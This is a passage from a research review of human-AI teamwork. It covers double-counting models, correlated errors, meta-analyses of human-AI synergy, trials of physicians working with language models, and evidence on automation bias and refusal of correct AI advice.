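| 10 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 75 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

With 10 clues, the AI adds so little new information that the harm from double counting outweighs it, and the person would do better without its estimate. Amin and colleagues call this impairment. With 50 clues, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. With 75 clues, the AI does better without a person who double counts, and Amin and colleagues would automate the decision. A person who allowed for the overlap would still do slightly better with the AI than the AI would alone.

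The pattern depends on the amount of overlap. With these values, if the person has less than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps, and the team beats both members until the AI becomes strong enough to do better alone. If the person has more than three quarters of them, the team never beats both. The best choice is then whichever of the two has more clues. Between half and three quarters, all three regimes appear as the AI improves. The lower limit is always one half, while the upper one is

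½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep double counting. But in their model the AI can use only the clues available to it, such as digital records. If the person has only 10% of the AI's clues and the other values are unchanged, the AI would need about 287 clues to do better alone than the two do together. If only 100 were available, the person with the AI would remain the best choice however good the software became.

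The thresholds also depend on the kind of mistake people make. People in this model ignore overlap and so give AI predictions too much weight, but the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave them too little on average. Underweighting AI predictions wastes good advice, but it also makes a weak AI less likely to do harm. No one has yet measured the overlap in particular professions, which Amin and colleagues leave to future research. The model is more useful for showing that a better AI can be a worse adviser than for predicting when a hospital should automate.

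### Shared errors and an AI of unknown quality

People often don't know how good an AI is at the task in front of them. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who knows their own record and how often the AI agrees with them, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They ask when the forecaster can use the AI and be sure of not doing worse than alone. With normally distributed errors and squared loss, the exact condition is

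γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error)

Here δ is the lowest covariance the person considers possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and γ is the highest they consider possible between their own errors and the AI's. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If the person is sure that δ is positive, and the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, a safe gain is always available. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a safe gain requires the AI to be more informative or the person less accurate. For example, if δ is 0.5 and error makes up 40% of the variance, γ must be below 0.2.

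This result depends on the forecaster being uncertain about the AI's quality. A forecaster who knew the AI's quality could benefit from any new information in its forecasts, even if the human's and AI's errors were positively correlated. The result also guarantees only augmentation, because Byun and Wilder compare the combined forecast with the human alone, not with the AI alone.

They then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Instructing the model to argue against the usual view lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. On the social science experiments, this raised the squared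 error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351 but made them more useful to combine with human ones. The combined error was 0.0049, compared with 0.0051 under the original instructions and 0.0052 for the best forecast from the human predictions alone. But this was the only one of 12 combinations of instructions and tasks that turned a positive correlation negative.

For yes-or-no decisions, the number of cases that the person and the AI both get wrong limits how well a team can do by choosing between their answers. In the hundred cases, the person errs 30 times and the AI 20 times. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 6 cases, and a team that always chose the right answer when one was available would score 94. They are actually both wrong in 10, a correlation of about 0.22, so the highest possible score is 90. If the person also made every one of the AI's 20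 errors, the correlation would be 0.76 and the highest possible score would be 80, so no way of choosing between their answers could beat the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues note that, for this reason, a less accurate partner can be valuable if its errors are independent of the other's.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim that above a certain correlation between team members, no rule that uses their answers and confidence can beat the better member. Their formulas are unreliable. They derive the threshold for members who are barely better than chance, where it roughly equals the members' accuracy, but apply it to members who are right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, their full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Their formula for the best possible team gives an accuracy of about 97.7% for two independent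 members who are each right 80% of the time. Both members are wrong 4% of the time, so choosing between their answers cannot achieve more than 96%. Under the paper's own assumptions about confidence, the best achievable accuracy is about 88%.

Their data still fit the general idea that shared errors limit a team. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model, combining answers by confidence improved accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points when the correlation was below their threshold. The average improvement above the threshold was 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

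### Answers that neither would have found alone

The ceiling of 90 out of the 100 cases applies to a team that chooses between two finished answers. A person who can ask an AI for a missing step or point out a mistake may reach an answer that neither had at the start. Riedl and Weidmann looked for this effect in data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models.

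Working alone, people answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39% for Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and people's abilities, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama was less accurate than people were. People with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone.

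The most direct evidence comes from questions that both the person and the AI were likely to get wrong. On these, teams scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by following the more accurate partner (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). People with above-average skill at working with AI scored 7.0 points higher than a hypothetical team that was right whenever either member was (0.2 to 13.5). This suggests that conversation can produce some of the gains that Hemmer and colleagues thought possible only through collaboration.

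The 7.0-point estimate is uncertain, since its interval almost reaches zero. It also depends on a statistical model of how each person and AI would have done alone. Part of the gain may come from asking the AI more than once, which needs no human judgement. Everyone in the main comparison worked alone first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result, but a further analysis that allowed for both gave similar results. Both language models are now several generations old, and a person could add little to a model that got nearly every question right.

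Skill at working with AI correlated only moderately with skill at working alone (0.34). People whose messages took account of what information the AI had and what it still needed did better with it, but not significantly better without it. Riedl and Weidmann did not assign anyone to write such messages, so they cannot tell whether the messages caused the better results. If the two skills are largely separate, an organisation that chose its best unaided performers to work with an AI might not get its best team.

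## Does a more accurate system lead to more accurate final decisions?

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published the first large review of experiments that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The review covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers found in the search, 74 qualified, providing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

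### Putting the experiments on one scale

The experiments measured different things, such as the share of images people classified correctly or the size of their errors. To combine them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into Hedges' g, which expresses it in standard deviations:

g = J × (mean score with AI − mean score of the baseline) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the groups. J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. With 20 people in each of two groups, J is 0.98. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

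Suppose many people work through the hundred cases from the first section and average 70 right answers alone and 75 with the AI, while the AI alone gets 80. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 points, g is about 0.5 compared with the human alone and −0.5 compared with the AI alone. If people's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same averages would give about 1 and −1. It is therefore hard to tell from g how many more right answers to expect without also knowing how much people's scores vary.

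In the 2024 review, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

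These averages combine two opposite results. When the human alone was better than the AI alone, the team beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the team scored 0.74 above the human alone but 0.54 below the AI. So people benefited from a system more accurate than they were, but lost part of its advantage. The AI's lead over unaided people was about 1.28 (0.74 + 0.54), and the teams kept roughly 58% of it. This is only a rough estimate, because each experiment has its own standard deviation.

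One set of experiments in the review used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each of several tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Equally accurate advice therefore produced synergy in only one of these two tasks.

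In both tasks, the person and the AI together could have been more accurate than either alone. If their errors had been independent, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given an accuracy of about 88% for the hotel reviews and 95% for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

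Riedl and Weidmann's data, described in the previous section, also allow a comparison of two AI systems on the same questions. GPT-4o alone was 32 percentage points more accurate than the small Llama model alone, but people gained only 8 points more from working with GPT-4o than from working with Llama. The more accurate system did lead to more accurate answers, but the improvement was only about a quarter of the difference between the two systems.

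The 2024 review also found that teams did worse than their better member when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) but not when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and is not significantly different from zero, but the two figures differ significantly from each other.

### A review that updates itself

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older than today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' automated review, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find new experiments and add their results. The table compares the 2024 review with the *AutoAnalysis* run of October 26, 2026. A positive g means people with AI did better than the baseline.

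| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect sizes with a score for the AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Human with AI against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Human with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two reviews share almost no studies, so their similar results rest on largely separate evidence. Generative AI has not removed the gap between augmentation and synergy. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) call this shortfall the "synergy gap" and say that few studies find true synergy.

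But the figure of −0.35 comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments behind the figure of 0.53. The other experiments, nearly nine in ten, had no score for the AI alone, so they could not have shown dominance in accuracy. The 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways, so −0.35 may not hold for all 451.

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, features of the experiments that went with better results. AI again helped people more when it was better than they were (p = 0.007). It outperformed people mainly at making decisions, while the two performed about equally well at creating things. Experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI had better results against both baselines. Experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over the human alone, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. Participants recruited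 through crowdwork platforms benefited less than others.

In the 2024 review, human-AI teams did best compared with their better member when that member was the human. This result did not clearly reappear in the newer data, where people who were better than the AI did not gain much from it. In such cases, a team only has to outperform the human working alone to achieve synergy, so the newer finding weakens the idea that synergy can be expected wherever people are ahead.

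### How far to trust the averages

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation between results that does not come from sampling error, was 97.7% for synergy in the 2024 review and 93.8% in the 2026 run. The true effect evidently differs a great deal from one setting to another, so the averages of −0.23 and −0.35 do not predict the effect in a particular hospital or company.

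The moderators might explain some of these differences, but the evidence for them is exploratory. Explanations and division of labour were not randomly assigned across experiments, so experiments with one of these features may also differ from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately and did not correct for the number of tests. In twenty tests of features that made no difference, one on average would still have a p-value below 0.05. The link between dividing the work and synergy (p = 0.031) therefore needs an experiment to confirm it.

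The reviews may overestimate the gains over the human alone. In both, smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that appears when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished. Neither review found significant evidence of this pattern for synergy. The negative result for synergy is also fairly stable. Leaving out any one paper from the 2024 review kept it between −0.28 and −0.19. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments from the 2026 review moved it from −0.35 to −0.20, still significantly below zero.

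The use of AI agents adds a different kind of uncertainty. The agents screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records, examined 2,403 papers more closely and included 420. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked a further 30 per stage. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-paper decisions, and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

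These checks are encouraging but small. Finding no errors in 30 papers means that as many as 10% of all papers could still have errors. Missed studies are harder to rule out. The agents rejected about 13,100 records at the first stage. If 1% of those qualified, the analysis would be missing about 130 papers, nearly a third of the number it included. A check of 30 decisions would probably not catch this.

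The baseline in both reviews also tends to be too high, because it is the score of whichever member did better in the experiment, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly lucky. Suppose the human, the AI and the team would each be right 70% of the time over a very large number of cases. On a test of 15 cases, the AI's score has a standard error of about 12 points. Even if the human's score were measured perfectly, the baseline would be the AI's score when that was above 70% and the human's 70% otherwise, which averages almost 75%. A team exactly as good as both would therefore appear nearly 5 points worse on average. With 500 cases, the apparent loss would be less than 1 point.

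The tests in the 2024 review ranged from 15 to 500 items, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this source of error, so the comparison is somewhat biased against teams. But the team sees the same cases as the AI and shares some of its luck, which reduces the bias. The bias also shrinks quickly when one member is clearly better, as the AI was with the hotel reviews, where it led by 18 points. The largest losses occurred when the AI was ahead, and its average lead there was too wide to be mainly luck. The choice of baseline probably accounts for only part of the measured loss.

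Whether this is an error depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only the cases tested, the AI's score on them is exact. Luck in the choice of cases matters only when someone uses the result to predict what will happen with new cases. An organisation making that prediction also has to choose the better member in advance, and the tournament on technology ventures illustrated how difficult that can be.

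### Physicians with language models

Several trials in medicine have tested physicians with a language model and also scored the model alone. So far, the individual trials are more informative than their pooled results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, the AI raised scores by 4.9 points on average, but Wang and colleagues would expect the result of a new study to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

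In the best-known trial, conducted by Goh and colleagues and dated 2024, 50 physicians worked on difficult diagnostic cases. According to Sánchez's October 2026 review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez treats this as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis and concludes that AI has not improved that kind of reasoning. Other trials have since found clear improvements.

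*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reports a trial of 92 physicians who decided how to manage five patients, for example which tests or treatments to order. The half who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the rest after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The scoring credited good suggestions without penalising bad ones, which favours longer answers. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points.

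*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same diagnostic cases as the 2024 trial, but with a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its own reasoning with the physician's. The 70 physicians received the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 clinicians, mostly French kidney specialists, diagnosed complex cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. An answer counted as right if the clinician's top three diagnoses included the correct one.

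In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical literature before it responds. Nobody was randomly assigned to work without CORA, so the improvement in accuracy includes any effect of considering the question a second time.

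The last column of the table gives the share of the AI's lead that reached the physicians' final answers:

share kept = (with AI − without AI) / (AI alone − without AI)

For the hundred cases, it is (75 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 50%.

| Trial | Physicians | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Patient management, GPT-4 (2025) | 92 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
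| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4, AI second (2026) | 70 in both groups | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4, AI first (2026) | 70 in both groups | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 (2026) | 97 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| Skin disease, CORA (2026) | 46 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

In every row, physicians with AI scored higher than physicians without it and lower than the AI alone. The share of the AI's advantage that physicians kept varies widely, and it does not depend only on how good the AI is. The two diagnostic trials with GPT-4 used the same cases, and unaided physicians scored about the same in both, as did the AI. Yet using the AI raised physicians' scores by 2 points in the first trial and 7 to 10 in the second. Everett and colleagues credit their customised system for the larger gain. Their participants were also more familiar with the technology;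 only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Some of the scores for the AI alone are uncertain. In the patient-management trial, the AI's score comes from 25 responses, and the 95% interval for the difference between assisted physicians and GPT-4 ran from 9 points worse to 7 points better. The trial therefore does not show whether the physicians matched the AI, fell short of it or beat it. Everett and colleagues scored the AI on 30 responses, and its lead over assisted physicians was not statistically significant. Their summary compares the AI's approximate median score, 90%, with the physicians' average scores. The AI's average was 87%, so the gap between averages is smaller than the one in the summary.

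The measured gain from AI also depends on which scores without AI are used as the baseline. Everett and colleagues had no separate group working without AI. They used the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI's opinion second, so that group's gain of 7 points may include some benefit from reconsidering. The kidney trial did have a separate group without AI, which scored 37.2%. Clinicians who were going to see GPT-5's suggestions scored only 25.4% on their first answers. Their gain is 32 points when measured from their own first answers, and 20 points when measured from the scores of the group without AI. Clinicians who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers, or the groups may have differed by chance.

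In that trial, clinicians' final answers were less accurate than GPT-5's mainly because they corrected only 85 of the 178 responses in which they were initially wrong and GPT-5 was right. GPT-5's wrong suggestions turned only one initially right answer into a wrong one.

Chanda and colleagues do not report CORA's own score on the physicians' questions in the skin trial, but their figures imply that it was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians were right in 521 cases at first and 608 at the end. When CORA was right and they were initially wrong, they corrected 110 of their errors and kept 61. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 31 times and changed it 17 times. In another six cases, they abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. The trial fails the test of human correction because the physicians kept 61 errors that CORA could have corrected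 but rejected only 31 of CORA's errors when they had the right answer. They finished with 36 fewer right answers than CORA.

Not every trial finds that AI makes physicians more accurate. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a language model approved by European regulators saved physicians time on rheumatology cases but did not improve their diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, the benefit depended on how the model presented its advice. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points with the model's standard answers and by 2.5 points with a list of possible diagnoses, but neither increase was statistically significant.

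At the other extreme, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan who had already received AI training. Bentegeac and colleagues report that those with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. Because both groups had the training, the trial measures the effect of access to the model among trained physicians, but not how much the training contributed.

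Most of this evidence comes from written cases, in which someone has already gathered the relevant facts. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues note that only 19 of the studies using real-world data were randomised trials. They also note that language models outperformed people in only a third of the review's direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. A model's lead over physicians may therefore be smaller in a clinic than on written cases, in which case physicians would lose less accuracy by overruling it there.

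A larger trial used cases closer to ordinary practice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) takes its test cases from questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. In a trial added in a later version of the paper, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six patients in April 2026. They used conventional resources for two patients, GPT-5.4 for two and anything they liked for two. Each plan's score combined the share of its actions that specialists considered appropriate with the share of all appropriate actions that it included, and serious errors counted more.

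Physicians with AI again did better than those without it but worse than leading models alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians with AI exchanged any messages with GPT-5.4, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 per case. They often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. Giving the model more of the case may not have helped much. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, an analysis of chat logs from two earlier trials, found that physicians who pasted in the whole case scored no better than those who summarised it or asked short questions.

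Wu and colleagues then calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if they had included everything GPT-5.4 suggested. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's suggestions alone, so each contained useful actions that the other lacked. This is weaker evidence of possible synergy than it seems, because GPT-5.4 was scored on its replies to the questions the physicians chose to ask. Those replies are easier to beat than a complete plan GPT-5.4 would write from the full case.

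## Do people follow the system too much or too little?

People who score below an AI even with its advice have usually rejected too much correct advice (self-anchoring) or accepted too much wrong advice (automation bias). Evidence of the system's accuracy may persuade people to accept more of its advice, but this can make automation bias more common. Warnings about its errors may persuade them to accept less, which can make self-anchoring more common.

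Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that international guidance on military AI concentrates on automation bias, although refusing good advice can do as much harm. Their example is the American warship USS Vincennes. In 1988 its combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

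### The dominance trap in seven clinical studies

Both mistakes can be counted in the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. The last two columns of the table are the rates that Schemmer and colleagues call RAIR and RSR, computed from the published counts of reliance patterns.

| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Accepted right advice when first wrong | Kept a right judgement against wrong advice |
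|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

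These rates are approximate because some published totals do not match the stated samples. Twelve radiologists reading 120 knee scans would make 1,440 decisions, but the counts add up to 1,548. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays would make 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288. The ECG total of 840 is twice the 420 decisions that 21 people would make on 20 recordings, perhaps because they decided a second time after seeing an explanation.

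Synergy appeared in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI, but not in any of the first four, where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues attribute this "dominance trap" to people relying too much on a strong AI and no longer correcting its errors.

Clinicians in the four failures resisted wrong advice in 85% to 91% of cases, more often than clinicians in two of the three successes, so giving in to wrong advice does not explain the failures. They were much worse at accepting right advice. Across the four failures, clinicians ended up with a wrong answer 1,339 times after refusing right advice and 169 times after accepting wrong advice.

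Eliminating automation bias would therefore have helped little. If the clinicians had never given up a right judgement for wrong advice, they would still have given fewer right answers than the AI in three of the four studies. The exception is the small-bowel study, where they were only 21 right answers behind the AI in 4,480 decisions. To overtake the AI by accepting more right advice, with everything else unchanged, they would have needed an acceptance rate of about 33% for the knee scans, 39% for the small bowel, 59% for the heart recordings and 65% for bleeding risk.

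Refusing advice does not always prevent synergy. The small-bowel and colitis studies drew on the same pool of 274 endoscopy professionals, who accepted correct advice 34% of the time in both. In the small-bowel study, the AI was right in more of the disagreements (534, against 397 for the clinicians), so this reluctance to accept advice lowered accuracy. In the colitis study, the clinicians were right in more of them (635, against 519 for the AI), so a similar reluctance helped.

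The AI scored about as well in the four failures (70% to 83%) as in the successes (73% to 80%), and the weakest AI, in the ECG study, was among the failures. In all four failures, the AI scored higher than the clinicians.

The diagnosis matters because Campagner and colleagues recommend "cognitive friction", meaning features that slow people down and make it harder to accept advice without thinking. They suggest, for example, asking for the person's judgement before showing the AI's. All seven studies already used this order, and in the four failures the clinicians needed to accept more advice. Friction might help people who see the AI's answer before committing to their own. The studies did not include people working this way, so they do not rule out that a strong AI leads people to correct it less in ordinary use.

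### When people refuse good advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found the same tendency in ten data sets containing more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes and predicting who would be arrested again. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and contradicted the person, who accepted its answer 34% of the time. In 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and contradicted the person, who kept their own answer 80% of the time. For every hundred cases, people therefore lost about 14 right answers by refusing correct advice and about 3 by accepting wrong advice. This evidence partly overlaps with the seven clinical studies, since both include the study of colorectal lesions.

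Berger and colleagues found that people relied on the AI too little overall and could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. People changed their minds 34% of the time when the advice was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so much of their resistance had little to do with the quality of the advice. Relying on the AI more would correct the first problem but not the second.

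Rejecting an AI's advice does more harm when the AI is very accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. With its help, the pathologists corrected 477 of their unassisted errors and made 32 new ones, 12 of them by adopting a wrong answer from the AI.

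These figures suggest little automation bias. The AI's help also raised the pathologists' accuracy substantially, from 83% to 91%, but the AI alone was right in 98% of the readings. The pathologists' final diagnoses were wrong 460 times, and in at least 340 of these cases the AI had given the right answer.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested whether people adjust their reliance on an aid when it gets better. Its 127 participants had to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid, and both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid varied. Participants with the aid always did worse than the best possible strategy would have done. The shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they should have relied on it most. The study attributes this to people not increasing their reliance enough as the aid improves.

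This offers another way to read the dominance trap: people may use a strong AI too little, not defer to it too much.

### Why people do worse than a reliable aid

Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey addressed this problem in a 2025 paper on highly reliable decision aids. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, a popular article that draws on the paper, argues that researchers studying decision aids have worried too much about cases where the system is wrong. Because some systems now outperform experts, according to the article, the more pressing case is when the system is right and the human disagrees.

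The article puts most weight on people's need to contribute. A radiologist who is legally and ethically responsible for a diagnosis may feel that just approving the AI's answer is not doing the job, even if approving every answer would give the best results. People also underestimate how good these systems are, even when they have seen the accuracy figures. And they trust human advice more, so they may dismiss an AI recommendation that they would have accepted from a colleague.

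Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, provide some support for the second explanation. They asked 36 people to detect financial fraud and told them that the decision aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. Someone who can't spot the errors of a 90% reliable aid would do best to follow it every time, unless their own accuracy is above 90%.

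The need to contribute is harder to establish as the main cause. It is a plausible motive for a radiologist, but the online participants who judged hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues had no patients or professional duty, and they still refused correct advice 60% to 70% of the time. Some of the refusal may have nothing to do with AI or a general distrust of machines. Campagner and colleagues note that self-anchoring is also called egocentric discounting, a term from research on how people take advice from one another.

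In-Mind suggests that systems indicate whether their confidence is low, medium or high, and which kinds of cases they handle badly, which could help people choose which advice to refuse. It does not recommend removing the human, since that would hold performance at the AI's level and give up any chance of synergy.

### When people accept bad advice

Experiments on mammography give a very different impression. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in *European Radiology* by Pesapane and colleagues, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The first reading was without AI, the second was with its recommendations, and the third was also with heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it. The AI placed each case on a scale of suspicion. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers moved 30% of its recommendations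 by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

When the altered recommendation appeared before the radiologist's own decision, the radiologist followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When it appeared afterwards, the radiologist gave up a correct first impression in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The second figure corresponds to automation bias as defined in the first section, and it is more than twice the rate in any of the four clinical studies where the AI led, even though some of the 180 first impressions may already have been wrong.

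Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found even larger effects in 27 radiologists, according to Sánchez. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate the harm.

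Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied how readers were affected by mistakes a commercial AI system had itself made. Ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated slightly less often on these images when using AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

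However, in the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it, so they evidently were not accepting everything it indicated. Both results could also have arisen if the readers had become more reluctant to call any case suspicious in the second round. A group that read the cases twice without AI would have tested this.

Advice can also do net harm even when it rarely changes people's decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25% as an important threshold. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, which corrected 29 assessments and made 38 wrong. Time pressure did not make them abandon right answers more often, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

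Checking only the diagnosis may miss some of the AI's influence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents who saw misleading risk estimates for breast images. Even when residents had put a case in the right diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the misleading estimate 19.4% of the time.

Laziness can also lead people to follow the system too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

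### What tips the balance

Part of the conflict between these results comes from how often the AI was wrong. Let e be the AI's error rate and h the person's accuracy alone. On yes-or-no questions, if their errors are independent and people keep the answers they share with the AI, the share of right answers lost to each mistake is

lost by accepting bad advice = e × h × (1 − RSR)

lost by refusing good advice = (1 − e) × (1 − h) × (1 − RAIR)

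Suppose a radiologist is right 86% of the time alone, gives up 34% of right judgements when the AI contradicts them, and refuses 66% of the AI's right advice when their own judgement is wrong. These figures are close to those of Pesapane's radiologists and Berger's pooled data, though no single study found all three. If the AI errs in 30% of cases, the radiologist loses 88 right answers per thousand cases by accepting bad advice (automation bias) and 65 by refusing good advice (self-anchoring). If the AI errs in 5% of cases, the radiologist loses 15 through automation bias and 88 through self-anchoring. Automation bias causes the greater loss when the AI's error rate is above about 24%, and self-anchoring does when it is below that.

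The mammography experiments were well above that level or close to it. Pesapane's team made at least 30% of the recommendations wrong, and Taib's team chose 28 of their 60 cases because the AI had got them wrong. Researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them, but the results do not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose. Pesapane and colleagues describe their study as a controlled demonstration with an error rate far above that of a system in clinical use.

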